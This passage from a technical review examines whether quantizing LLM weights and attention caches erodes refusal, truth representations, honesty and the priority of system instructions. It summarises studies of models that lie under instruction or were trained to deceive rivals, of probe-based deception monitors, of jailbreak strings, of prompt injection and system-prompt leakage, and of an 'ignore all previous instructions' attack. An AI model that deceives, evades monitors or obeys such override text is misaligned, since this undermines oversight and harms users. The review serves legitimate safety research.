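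Whether refusal lies in such narrow channels is less clear. Xu and colleagues rounded only the half of the channels with the smallest activations, in the single layer where rounding did the most harm. This changed none of Qwen's 515 refusals and 12 of Mistral-7B's 328. They don't state which rounding step they used. If they kept the coarse step set by the outliers, the result is strong evidence that Qwen's refusal does not depend on its smallest channels. If they computed a new step from the small channels alone, the rounding erased very little, and the result provides almost no evidence either way.

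### Keys and values

Rounding the keys caused most of the lost refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 92.2% of its refusals when only the keys were rounded to 4 bits, and 0.6% when only the values were. In Mistral-7B the figures were closer, at 11.6% and 8.8%, and in Phi-3.5-mini rounding the values did slightly more harm than rounding the keys.

Attention uses keys and values differently. To weight an earlier token, the model first computes the score q·k/√n, where q is the current token's query, k is the earlier token's key and n is the number of entries in each. It then takes the exponential of each score and scales the results into weights that add up to 1. An error e in the key changes the score by q·e/√n, and an increase of 1 makes that token count 2.7 times as much relative to the others. The model then uses these weights to average the values, so independent errors in the values partly cancel.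 Qwen's keys also had larger errors than its values, with a mean squared error about 35 times as high.

This suggests how rounding the cache could prevent a refusal even though the weights that produce refusals are intact. Just before replying, the model gathers information about the request from earlier tokens. If errors in the keys direct attention to the wrong tokens, the model may not pick up the information that the request is harmful.

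### A diagnostic and its repairs

Xu and colleagues turned the range formula into a test that predicts which repair will work. They first round the cache of one layer at a time to find the layer that costs the most refusals. In that layer, they compare one shared step with a separate step for each channel and compute

per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate steps) / (flip rate with one step)

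For Mistral-7B's layer 3, the flip rate fell from 34.2% to 7.9%, a reduction of 77%. They also count how many layers cost refusals when rounded alone. From the two numbers they distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", the reduction is above 70%. Refusal lies in narrow channels, and giving each group of 64 channels its own step should restore it.
- In "outlier-as-safety", the reduction is below 30%. Refusal lies in the outlier channels themselves, so finer steps won't help and the layer should stay at 16 bits.
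- In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each contribute some damage, so repairing one or two is not enough.

The layer scans did show a real difference between models. On AdvBench, rounding layer 0 alone to 3 bits removed 83% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals and rounding layer 27 alone removed 56%, while none of the other 26 layers removed more than 1.6%. In Mistral-7B, 11 of the 32 layers each removed more than 10% when rounded alone. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* proposes that this difference reconciles accounts of refusal as one direction with accounts of it as many, because models range from concentrated to distributed. Xu and colleagues add that a model's place in this range depends on its post-training and not its architecture. To show that, they would need to compare models that differ only in post-training, but their eleven models also differ in size and pretraining.

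The repairs worked well in several models. The table leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which had almost nothing to repair at 4 bits.

| Model and cache | Per-channel reduction | Repair | Refusals lost, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 55% | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% → 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 100% | Groups of 64 | 91.8% → 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 2-bit | 75% | Groups of 64 | 46.2% → 2.5% |
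| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 88% | Groups of 64 | 51.6% → 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | 56% | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% → 6.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 50% | Groups of 64 | 19.9% → 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit | 89% | Groups of 64 | 10.2% → 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 77% | Groups of 64 | 15.2% → 7.3% |

These repairs take more memory than Xu and colleagues report. Their figure of 7% extra for Qwen is the share of layers kept at 16 bits (2 of 28). But a 16-bit layer takes four times the memory of a 4-bit one, so the cache grows by about 21%. The repair is still worthwhile for Qwen, but not for Phi-3.5-mini. With 15 of Phi's 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3, its cache averages 9.1 bits per value. A plain 8-bit cache would be smaller, and Phi lost only 0.6% of its refusals when using one.

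The diagnostic is less convincing than the repairs. No model scored below 30%, so the outlier-as-safety type has no clear example. Gemma's perfect score reflects a drop from three flips to zero. For scores between 30% and 70%, the published rule keeps the worst layer or layers in 16-bit and uses groups of 64 elsewhere, but Qwen, Phi and Yi-1.5-9B all scored in this range and none got that combination.

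Qwen's score also depends on the prompts, and was 55% on the small calibration set and 74% on AdvBench. With the higher score and only two fragile layers, the recommended repair would have been groups of 64 alone, but Qwen still lost 88.2% of its refusals with that repair.

KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own step, did much better on Qwen, cutting the lost refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 13.8%. Groups of 64 may have been too coarse for Qwen because most of them still contained an outlier. At 2 bits, KIVI cut Gemma's losses from 91.8% to 2.9%, but DeepSeek-7B still lost 66% of its refusals despite a per-channel reduction of 88%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the score more reliably predicts whether finer steps will help than how much they will help.

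They also tried a Hadamard rotation, which spreads outliers over many channels. At 2 bits, it repaired Gemma completely but raised Qwen's losses from 80.2% to 92.4%. They take this as a sign that Qwen's refusal overlaps with its outliers. But at 4 bits the same rotation reduced Qwen's losses to 78.6%, and Qwen is so damaged at 2 bits that it provides poor evidence of where refusal is located.

### Do safety directions carry little energy?

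The paper's abstract describes safety features as 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding noise than the representation as a whole. This is the idea that refusal depends on directions along which activations vary little, stated as a number. The argument uses an energy ratio,

α = (|h_S|² / k) / (|h|² / d)

where h is an activation with d coordinates and h_S is its projection onto k safety directions. The ratio compares the squared length per safety direction with the average per direction. If rounding noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio is |h_S|²/(kσ²) along the safety directions and |h|²/(dσ²) overall. Dividing the first by the second gives α. With α = 0.01, the safety directions are therefore 100 times more vulnerable.

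The algebra is correct, but Xu and colleagues assumed that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01 without measuring it. They chose this range because it would explain why refusal can fail while perplexity barely changes. Their main example is Mistral-7B at 4 bits, but its overall refusal rate hardly changed.

The assumed values are also extreme. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 of its length, or 1.6%. For α to be 0.01, the component along the refusal direction would have to be a tenth of that, or 0.16%.

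Varshney's measurements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, make it hard to describe refusal as a faint signal. The distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 33 to 61 times the spread of a single coordinate. In an even mix of the two kinds of prompt, each mean lies half that distance from the centre, so the variance along the refusal direction is at least (33/2)², or about 270, times that of a typical coordinate. The measurements do not determine α, because it also counts the constant part of each activation, including the outlier channels that can make up most of its length. They also come from the residual stream, not the cache. Anyone with the activations could compute α in a few lines of code.

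In their one direct test, Xu and colleagues computed a refusal direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts at the most fragile layer of each of two models, then measured how far the 3-bit rounding error extended along it.

| Model and layer | Total error | Error along the refusal direction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 0 | 131.7 | 7.50 | 5.7% |
| Mistral-7B, layer 3 | 29.2 | 0.91 | 3.1% |

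The reported error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in Qwen. But Qwen's total error was also 4.5 times larger, so the share of error along that direction differs by a factor of only 1.8. Most of the gap comes from Qwen's larger errors overall, which fits its very high perplexity.

It is also unclear what the probe measured. The refusal direction is in the residual stream, which has 3,584 dimensions in Qwen-2.5-7B, while a key or value vector in that model has 512. Taking a dot product between the two requires first mapping one space into the other. The attention block's output matrix is a natural map for values, but keys have no equivalent because the model uses them only to compute attention scores and never adds them to the residual stream. The researchers give no mapping. The choice of space matters because a randomly oriented error would have about 3.5% of its length along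 a given direction in 512 dimensions, but only 1.3% in 3,584.

Layer 0 is also an odd place to look for refusal, because only one attention layer could have carried information from the rest of the prompt to the last token. Arditi and colleagues chose their layer by testing which direction controlled refusal, and the probe did not include that test.

Research on another kind of compression offers better evidence that damaged context can weaken the refusal signal. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) examines encoders that replace a text with a compact representation for a language model to read. The compressed text kept its meaning, but the models refused less, and their activations extended less far along the refusal direction. Adjusting the compressed representation brought refusal nearly back to normal without retraining. Researchers could test a rounded cache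 in a similar way by recomputing the refusal direction, measuring how far each prompt's activations extend along it, and checking whether restoring that distance restores refusal.

### What carries over to weight quantization

Weights that share a scale have the same problem, but common 4-bit formats use each scale for only 32 to 128 weights, which is closer to the repaired caches than to the ones that failed. Outlier activations also don't affect the step size used to round weights.

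A model that is sensitive to cache rounding isn't necessarily sensitive to weight rounding either. Qwen-2.5-7B's refusal rate fell 89 points with a 4-bit cache, but Twagirayezu and Mitra found a drop of only 6.6 points when they rounded its weights to 4 bits with GPTQ. The two tests used different prompts and counted refusals differently, but those differences are hardly enough to explain the gap.

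The high cosines that Kadadekar measured in weight-quantized models give no sign that noise overwhelmed the refusal direction. *Technical Report 146*, which covers the same measurements, nevertheless calls the direction "behaviorally ineffective" in the builds that lost refusal, because the cosine didn't correlate with the loss of refusal. That lack of correlation can't show whether adding or removing the direction still changes behavior. The report also found that first-token certainty fell under AWQ and rose under GPTQ, though both methods produced builds that refused less.

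Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits, so their thresholds may be too optimistic for people who combine a rounded cache with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights adds its own error, and if that error has already narrowed a model's decision margins, smaller errors in the cache will be enough to flip its decisions.

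## Do representations of truth survive, and does honesty survive with them?

Chat models quantized to 4 bits still separate true statements from false ones internally, and they judge simple statements almost as accurately as before quantization. Researchers have mostly not tested whether quantization makes a model less honest. The main study measured accuracy and whether models obeyed instructions to lie, which full-precision models also obeyed.

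A model has a truth direction if its activations for true and false statements differ consistently along some direction. It is honest if it tends to say what it represents as true. Honesty differs from accuracy, which also depends on what the model has learned. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, measures accuracy, so a model that has learned a misconception and repeats it gets the question wrong without being dishonest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other.

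### The truth direction

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and recorded the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ends each one. They then subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones, the same difference-in-means method used for the refusal direction.

They then tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. In the 13-billion-weight model, they took a direction from statements about cities and added it while the model judged false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones. Adding the direction scored 0.85, and subtracting it while the model judged true statements scored 0.97. A direction found by logistic regression, a standard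 way to train a classifier, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it told true from false about as accurately. Two probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) can therefore be about equally accurate even when one's direction affects the model's answers much less than the other's.

Truth also takes up more than one direction. Probes trained on ordinary statements often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain this in *Truth is Universal* (2024) with two directions. One, here called g, points from false to true for all statements. The other, p, points from false to true for ordinary statements and from true to false for negated ones. Ordinary statements therefore separate along g + p and negated ones along g − p. If g and p are at right angles, the dot product of these two is

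(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

When p is longer than g, this is negative, and a probe trained only on ordinary statements scores false negated statements above true ones. A test of whether rounding preserves the truth direction should therefore include both ordinary and negated statements.

### Accuracy on true and false statements

Fu, Long and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights in *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025). They quantized the models to 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, and to 2 bits with AQLM, a form of vector quantization. The models had to label statements on six topics as true or false. Some statements were plain, some contained "not", and some joined two claims with "and" or "or". A further 4,450 statements, called CommonClaim, were more ambiguous or controversial.

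AQLM stores each group of eight weights in 16 bits. The one-list version uses one pattern from a list of 65,536, and the two-list version uses the sum of two patterns, each from a list of 256. Some AQLM builds, including all the 2-bit builds in the table, had further training after compression, known as PV-tuning. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Model and build | Plain | "Not" | "And" | "Or" | CommonClaim |
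|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16-bit | 97.2 | 93.2 | 95.0 | 55.9 | 77.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.4 | 54.6 | 76.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 96.8 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 59.4 | 74.9 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, one list | 85.1 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 48.8 | 75.9 |
| AQLM, 2-bit, two lists | 68.5 | 49.4 | 81.1 | 63.5 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 16-bit | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 | 90.2 | 79.3 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 97.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 74.9 |
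| AQLM, 2-bit, one list | 97.2 | 94.8 | 93.4 | 84.0 | 75.4 |

Accuracy on plain, "not" and "and" statements fell by at most 4.6 points in 10 of the 11 builds tested this way at 4 bits. The exception was the AWQ build of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy fell from 91.8% to 73.7% on "and" statements and from 58.2% to 41.6% on "or" statements. The GPTQ build of the same model lost almost nothing on either. About half the "or" statements are true, so 41.6% is worse than guessing. The AWQ build may have tended to give the wrong answer on these statements, or given replies that were neither "true" nor "false". It still got 94.1% of plain statements right, so it had not lost the facts.

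The 2-bit results depend heavily on how the model was quantized. The two-list copy of Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance on "not" statements, and a two-list copy of an older Mistral 7B model did nearly as badly, falling from 86.2% to 52.7%. Fu and colleagues swap the names of the two versions in their discussion and present the two-list one as the remedy. Their table of results is more plausible, because a list of 65,536 free patterns can fit the weights more closely than sums drawn from two short lists.

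The two-list Llama copy may have failed on "not" because it favoured one answer whatever the statement, which would give an accuracy of about 50%. The failure doesn't mean that it simply ignored the word. It was right on 68.5% of the plain statements, so if it had given each negated statement the same label as the plain version, it would have been right on about 31.5% of the negated ones.

The larger model lost much less at 2 bits, at most 6.2 points on any kind of statement. PV-tuning may have helped, since Llama-3-70B, a slightly older model whose 2-bit copy was not PV-tuned, fell from 91.4% to 68.8% on "or" statements.

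### Questions that invite common errors

Scores on TruthfulQA fell a little at 4 bits and more at 2 bits. With 16-bit weights, Llama-3.1-8B gave the highest probability to the best answer on 38.6% of the multiple-choice questions. Its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds did so on 36.5% and 36.3%, or about 18 fewer of the 817 questions. The 2-bit builds scored 31.9% and 30.6%. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds multiple-choice scores on this test mostly stable under quantization, with some variation by model and method.

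When the models wrote their own answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged how many were truthful and how many were informative. The one-list 2-bit copy was truthful about as often as the original (59.7% against 60.1%) but informative more often (44.2% against 27.5%). The models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The 2-bit copy probably gave that reply less often, which would be a change in caution or instruction-following more than in knowledge. Fu and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get an overall score, which makes the 2-bit copy look much better than the original.

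DoLa, a method that chooses each token by comparing the predictions of late and early layers, offset much of the multiple-choice loss. On a score based on the probability the model gives to all the correct options, the gap between the original and the one-list 2-bit copy shrank from 7.0 points to 2.1. DoLa also raised the original's score, so part of its benefit is unrelated to quantization.

### Instructions to lie

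*Quantized but Deceptive?* tested models with three kinds of prompt. Before each statement, a prompt told the model that it was an honest assistant, a neutral judge of correctness, or "a dishonest assistant that always lies". GPT-4o wrote five variants of each prompt. Honest and neutral prompts kept the answers accurate and stable, while deceptive prompts often made the models give false answers.

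Fu and colleagues found that deceptive prompts overturned truthful answers in full-precision, 4-bit and 2-bit models alike. They describe quantized models as very susceptible to misleading prompts and conclude that quantization introduces some of this susceptibility, but their comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Quantization could still make the effect somewhat stronger, but they list its influence on susceptibility as a question for future work.

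It is also doubtful that the test measures honesty. A model that answers falsely because it was told to is following instructions, which Marks and Tegmark explicitly distinguish from their notion of truth. If quantization made a model worse at following instructions, the model might lie less often under these prompts and appear more honest. A better test would give the model a reason to lie without ordering it to, then compare its answer with the one it gives when it has no such reason. MASK works roughly this way, so running it on a 16-bit model and its quantized copy would measure any change in honesty much more directly.

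### What a newly trained probe shows

Fu and colleagues also looked for representations of truth inside the models. They trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on activations from the last token before the answer, using five topics for training and the sixth for testing. In both the 16-bit and AWQ versions of Llama-3.1-8B, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off near 100%. The curves were almost the same under honest and deceptive prompts. They conclude that quantized models "know" the truth even while giving false answers.

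*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) gives further evidence that the information is present. In NF4 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, linear probes separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 (1 is a perfect ranking) on four datasets. The paper has no full-precision baseline, so we can't tell from these scores whether quantization weakened the signal. Fu and colleagues found a slight weakening in Llama-3.1-8B. They divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, and the ratio was highest in the original model.

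Both studies trained their probes on the quantized model's own activations. If rounding had rotated the truth direction by 30 degrees, a new probe would have learned the rotated direction and could have scored just as well. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the direction, as the weak effect of the logistic regression direction in the Llama-2 experiment shows.

Probe results are also harder to interpret under deceptive prompts. Just before a model answers, its activations presumably also contain the answer it is about to give. If the model always lies, that answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe trained on such cases could score perfectly by detecting the answer and reversing it. The model would still have needed to represent the truth earlier to work out the lie, but the probe might not be detecting that representation.

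*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how misleading this ambiguity can be, though in unquantized models. The system prompt gave the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the expected answer are the same, so training a probe only on those conversations can't separate the two. Such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals in a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been rewarded in training for deceiving them, so it ranked nearly all of those conversations backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true bit could still be decoded.

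Retraining a probe can also create differences that a fixed probe doesn't show. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. For each variant, Jayabahu fitted a new probe to conversations with allies, and these probes' AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe carried over from another instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. Someone who trains one probe on a 16-bit model and another on its quantized copy could therefore mistake a difference between the probes for damage from rounding.

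### Does the original probe work on a quantized copy?

The cleaner test is to train a probe on the full-precision model, freeze it, and run it on the quantized copy. No published study appears to have done this for a truth or deception probe. This matters in practice because developers may use such probes to monitor models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), for example, tests whether probes trained on simple honest and deceptive examples can detect when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is hiding insider trading.

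*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) provides the closest available evidence. Duan trained linear probes on the 16-bit versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then applied the probes, without retraining them, to activations from quantized copies of the models.

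| Change to the model | Median change in AUROC | Tests with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or NF4, both models | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ, Qwen only | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations, Qwen only | −0.006 | 0.8% |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank additions | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| The same kind of fine-tuning on an NF4 model | −0.057 | 53.8% |

AUROC stayed at or above 0.70, Duan's threshold for a usable probe, in all 840 tests on quantized models. These tests are far from independent, since they cover only 28 combinations of model, monitor and build, each repeated for six layers and five training samples. But the contrast with fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. The result also agrees with Makarov's finding that toxicity vectors from the original model still worked on NF4 copies.

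A truth probe would probably transfer about as well, but some kinds of information may be less robust than others. The personal-information probe was much more fragile than the other probes across all the updates Duan tested, including fine-tuning. As in Varshney's simulations, a monitor with a fixed threshold could also start missing lies or flagging honest answers while its AUROC stays the same.

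Researchers could use the existing statements to find out, with little effort, whether a truth direction survives quantization. They would take a truth probe trained on the 16-bit model and run it on the quantized copy, leaving the probe and its threshold unchanged and including negated statements in the test. They could also add the original direction to the copy's activations, as Marks and Tegmark did at full precision, to see whether it still changes the model's answers.

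Even a probe that transfers perfectly to a quantized model may be a poor lie detector. Anthropic fine-tuned open models to report whether they had just lied, and their AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others. These detectors were whole models rather than linear probes, but the loss on new kinds of lie was far larger than the typical loss Duan measured from quantization.

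## Does the priority of system instructions over user instructions survive?

No published study appears to have tested a model and its quantized copies on the same conflicts between system and user instructions. The closest evidence comes from quantizing the attention cache, where a safety system prompt usually prevented the loss of refusals at 3 and 4 bits but increased it at 2 bits in four of nine models.

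A system instruction is text that a developer places before the conversation, such as the rules for a customer service bot. The instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024, ranks system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above text from tools and documents. Models have to learn this ranking in training because they receive all text as one sequence of tokens, with only template markers to show who wrote what.

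### How researchers measure it

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow the instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions take priority over user instructions. The benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks. In one example, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from whatever the user sends, and the user sends a text with a request to translate it into Spanish. A model that follows the hierarchy lists the verbs. Other tasks include guarding a password and ignoring commands in a tool's output.

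The benchmark has three settings. The reference setting puts compatible instructions into a single user message to measure basic ability. The aligned setting spreads these compatible instructions over several levels of the hierarchy. The conflict setting adds a lower-ranking instruction that contradicts the main one. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
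|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Qwen-2 72B did best among the open models. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0 on the verb task when the user asked for something else, but 89.1 in the reference setting. A reply that follows both instructions also loses points, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model ignored the system message.

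These are older models, and some newer ones do far better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts and found compliance rates from 32.9% to 97.8%. In one, the system message forbids the word "example" and the user asks for a couple of examples. On average, models upheld system instructions against users 84.6% of the time, but upheld users' instructions against text from tools only 69.6% of the time. The benchmark also has 365 scenarios without a conflict, to check whether a model can do the task at all.

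These low scores limit the drop that any test of quantization can measure. A quantized copy of Llama-3.1-70B could lose at most 14 points on IHEval, even if rounding completely removed the priority of system instructions over user instructions.

### Is there a direction for it?

Researchers have not established a single direction for the hierarchy comparable to the refusal direction. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead changed which instruction the model follows by editing the value vectors that the attention cache stores for each instruction's tokens.

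Their method, V-Steer, starts by running the prompt once and noting the first token that the model is about to write. For each attention head, it then estimates how much every earlier token t contributes to that choice:

c_t = α_t · (u·v_t)

Here α_t is the attention weight on the token, v_t is its value vector, and u is the direction in which that head's output raises the score of the chosen token. Summing c_t over the system instruction gives A, and summing it over the user's conflicting instruction gives B.

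In heads where B exceeds A by a set margin, V-Steer lengthens the value vectors of the system instruction and shortens those of the user instruction. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so this has the same effect as giving the system instruction more attention. The model then generates its reply from the edited cache.

The next table shows how often three models followed the system instruction in simple conflicts with the user instruction, such as when the two specified different languages for the answer. The reminder was a sentence in the system message stating that the model must always follow the constraint.

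| Model | No intervention | Reminder | V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6% | 10.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 31.7% | 92.0% |

The models had retained the system instruction, since reweighting it was enough to make them follow it. But the experiment doesn't show that they represent its priority over user instructions, because the researchers specify which instruction V-Steer should prioritize.

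V-Steer can also shift priority towards the lower-ranked instruction. Another test put both instructions in the user message, one from a senior person, such as a chief executive, and one from a junior person, such as an intern. When V-Steer favoured the junior person's instruction, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that followed the senior person's instruction fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

So there is no known direction to compare before and after rounding, but a researcher could compare the balance between A and B instead. That balance depends on attention weights, which can change sharply when the cached keys contain errors. Rounding the cache could therefore disturb the priority of system instructions over user instructions even if it left refusal intact, but no one seems to have tested this.

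### A safety prompt in a rounded cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu and colleagues also tested a system prompt that tells the model to refuse requests involving illegal activity, violence or harmful content. They gave nine models this prompt with the AdvBench requests, and rounded the prompt's cache entries like all the others. The table shows the share of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance, without and with the prompt.

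| Model | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% → 0.6% | 17.1% → 2.7% | 79.9% → 44.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 12.5% → 0.8% | 12.8% → 2.1% | 95.0% → 72.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.0% → 0.2% | 47.1% → 14.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% → 0.2% | 20.1% → 3.1% | 83.1% → 71.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% → 0.0% | 43.7% → 25.6% | 98.2% → 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% → 1.4% | 51.6% → 11.1% | 85.5% → 91.6% |
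| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% → 0.2% | 1.7% → 0.2% | 58.1% → 74.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.2% | 91.8% → 97.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% → 79.9% | 80.6% → 83.4% | 79.6% → 90.2% |

The prompt reduced the losses in all nine models at 4 bits and in eight at 3 bits. The largest gain was 40.6 points, in DeepSeek-7B at 3 bits.

The two percentages in each cell have different bases, because the prompt also made the full-precision models refuse more. Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 requests without the prompt and, judging from the published percentages, about 512 with it. At 2 bits, it kept about 66 of the 328 refusals without the prompt and about 282 of the 512 with it, so the prompt helped more than the table suggests. Qwen-2.5-7B at 2 bits kept about 105 refusals without the prompt and only about 50 with it, so the different bases don't explain the harm there.

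Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to noise from the prompt's own cache entries, which the quantizer also damages. They argue that the prompt still helps models whose refusal is spread over many layers, because some of those layers stay intact.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The paper counts all 40 layers of Mistral-Small-24B as vulnerable here but none of them in its main results. Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen have similar numbers of vulnerable layers (nine and eight), but only Phi-3.5-mini benefited from the prompt. The encyclopedia text in the paper's earlier test also added rounded entries but did not systematically worsen the damage. Keeping only the system prompt's entries at 16 bits would test the explanation directly.

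This experiment also provides little evidence about priority. The system prompt and the model's safety training both call for refusal, so a model could ignore the prompt and still refuse. Gemma-2 has no system role, so its safety prompt went into the user message, where it had no higher rank than the request.

The same study includes 12 scripted conversations that lead up to a harmful request, and at least one of them tells the model to ignore all previous instructions. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost six of its eight refusals and Mistral-7B lost none of its six. But Qwen loses most of its refusals at 4 bits anyway, and none of these conversations has a system instruction that conflicts with the user's.

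### Tests that come closer to a real conflict

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested a system instruction against a user's request, but they compressed the cache by deleting entries instead of rounding them. Their system prompts contained an ordinary task instruction and a command not to reveal the prompt. In one test the user asked the model to do the task, and in another to reveal its instructions.

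With more entries deleted, Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B mostly kept following the task instruction but began to leak the prompt. At very high compression they leaked less again, because they had lost the text they would have leaked. Much of the problem came from uneven deletion. When the command not to reveal the prompt came first, several methods deleted more entries from it than from the task instruction. Reversing the order made the models much worse at following the task instruction.

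Rounding keeps an entry for every token, so it can't delete one instruction and keep another. It could still damage some instructions more than others, and an average instruction-following score would hide this, as it did for deletion.

Tests of prompt injection, in which a document or tool output contains an unauthorized command, provide even less evidence. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compares six models, only one of them 4-bit. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on the 4-bit Qwen-2.5-14B and 47.0% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B. There are no results for the 14B model at full precision, so the effect of quantization can't be separated from the effect of size.

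Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, searched for a string that would make a 4-bit Qwen3-4B comply with harmful requests while the original model refused. On 64 new requests, the string raised the number of 4-bit replies that began with "Sure" from 2 to 37, and 41 replies used the LaTeX format that the string seemed to specify. In the original model, replies that opened with a refusal rose from 14 to 33. The same string can thus work as a formatting instruction in one version and prompt more refusals in the other. But over the full test set, the gap between the two versions in the rate of replies judged harmful grew only from 8.2 to 13.6 points. The attack also didn't involve a system instruction.

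### Why refusal results don't carry over

The priority of system instructions over user instructions depends on who gave each instruction and how it relates to others in the prompt, while refusal depends mostly on what a request asks for. A model can therefore recognize dangerous requests and still follow a harmless user instruction that the developer has forbidden.

*ACE-Compression* reports that 4-bit models score close to their originals on IFEval, a test with checkable instructions, in most of the model groups it covers. This shows that the models can follow instructions, but not which instruction they follow when system and user instructions conflict.

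The two abilities can also change separately. Agnihotri and colleagues measured both in Qwen3-4B:

| Build | Instructions followed | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83.3% | 14.7% |
| 8-bit | 80.3% | 13.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 77.7% | 11.0% |
| Plain 4-bit | 82.3% | 19.0% |

The AWQ build followed fewer instructions but fulfilled fewer harmful requests, while the plain 4-bit build did roughly the reverse. With 300 prompts in each test, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance could produce, so the table is only weak evidence of separate effects.

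The gap is much larger in the cache study. With the 6-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 28% of its refusals, but its strict pass rate on IFEval fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, so testing only refusal would have badly underestimated the damage.

Results on one kind of refusal test are a poor guide to results on another. In Kaya's experiment, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B refused 12.4% of harmless requests written like jailbreaks, down from 21.0%, but its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. Using refusal results to predict whether system instructions keep their priority over user instructions would require a much larger extrapolation.

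### The missing experiment

A direct test would give an original model and its builds the same pairs of conflicting instructions, with the roles swapped in half of the prompts. In one version, the system message asks for the verbs and the user asks for a Spanish translation. In the other, the system message asks for the translation and the user asks for the verbs. Let a_s be the share of replies that list the verbs when that instruction comes from the system, and a_u the share when it comes from the user. The effect of the role is

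a_s − a_u

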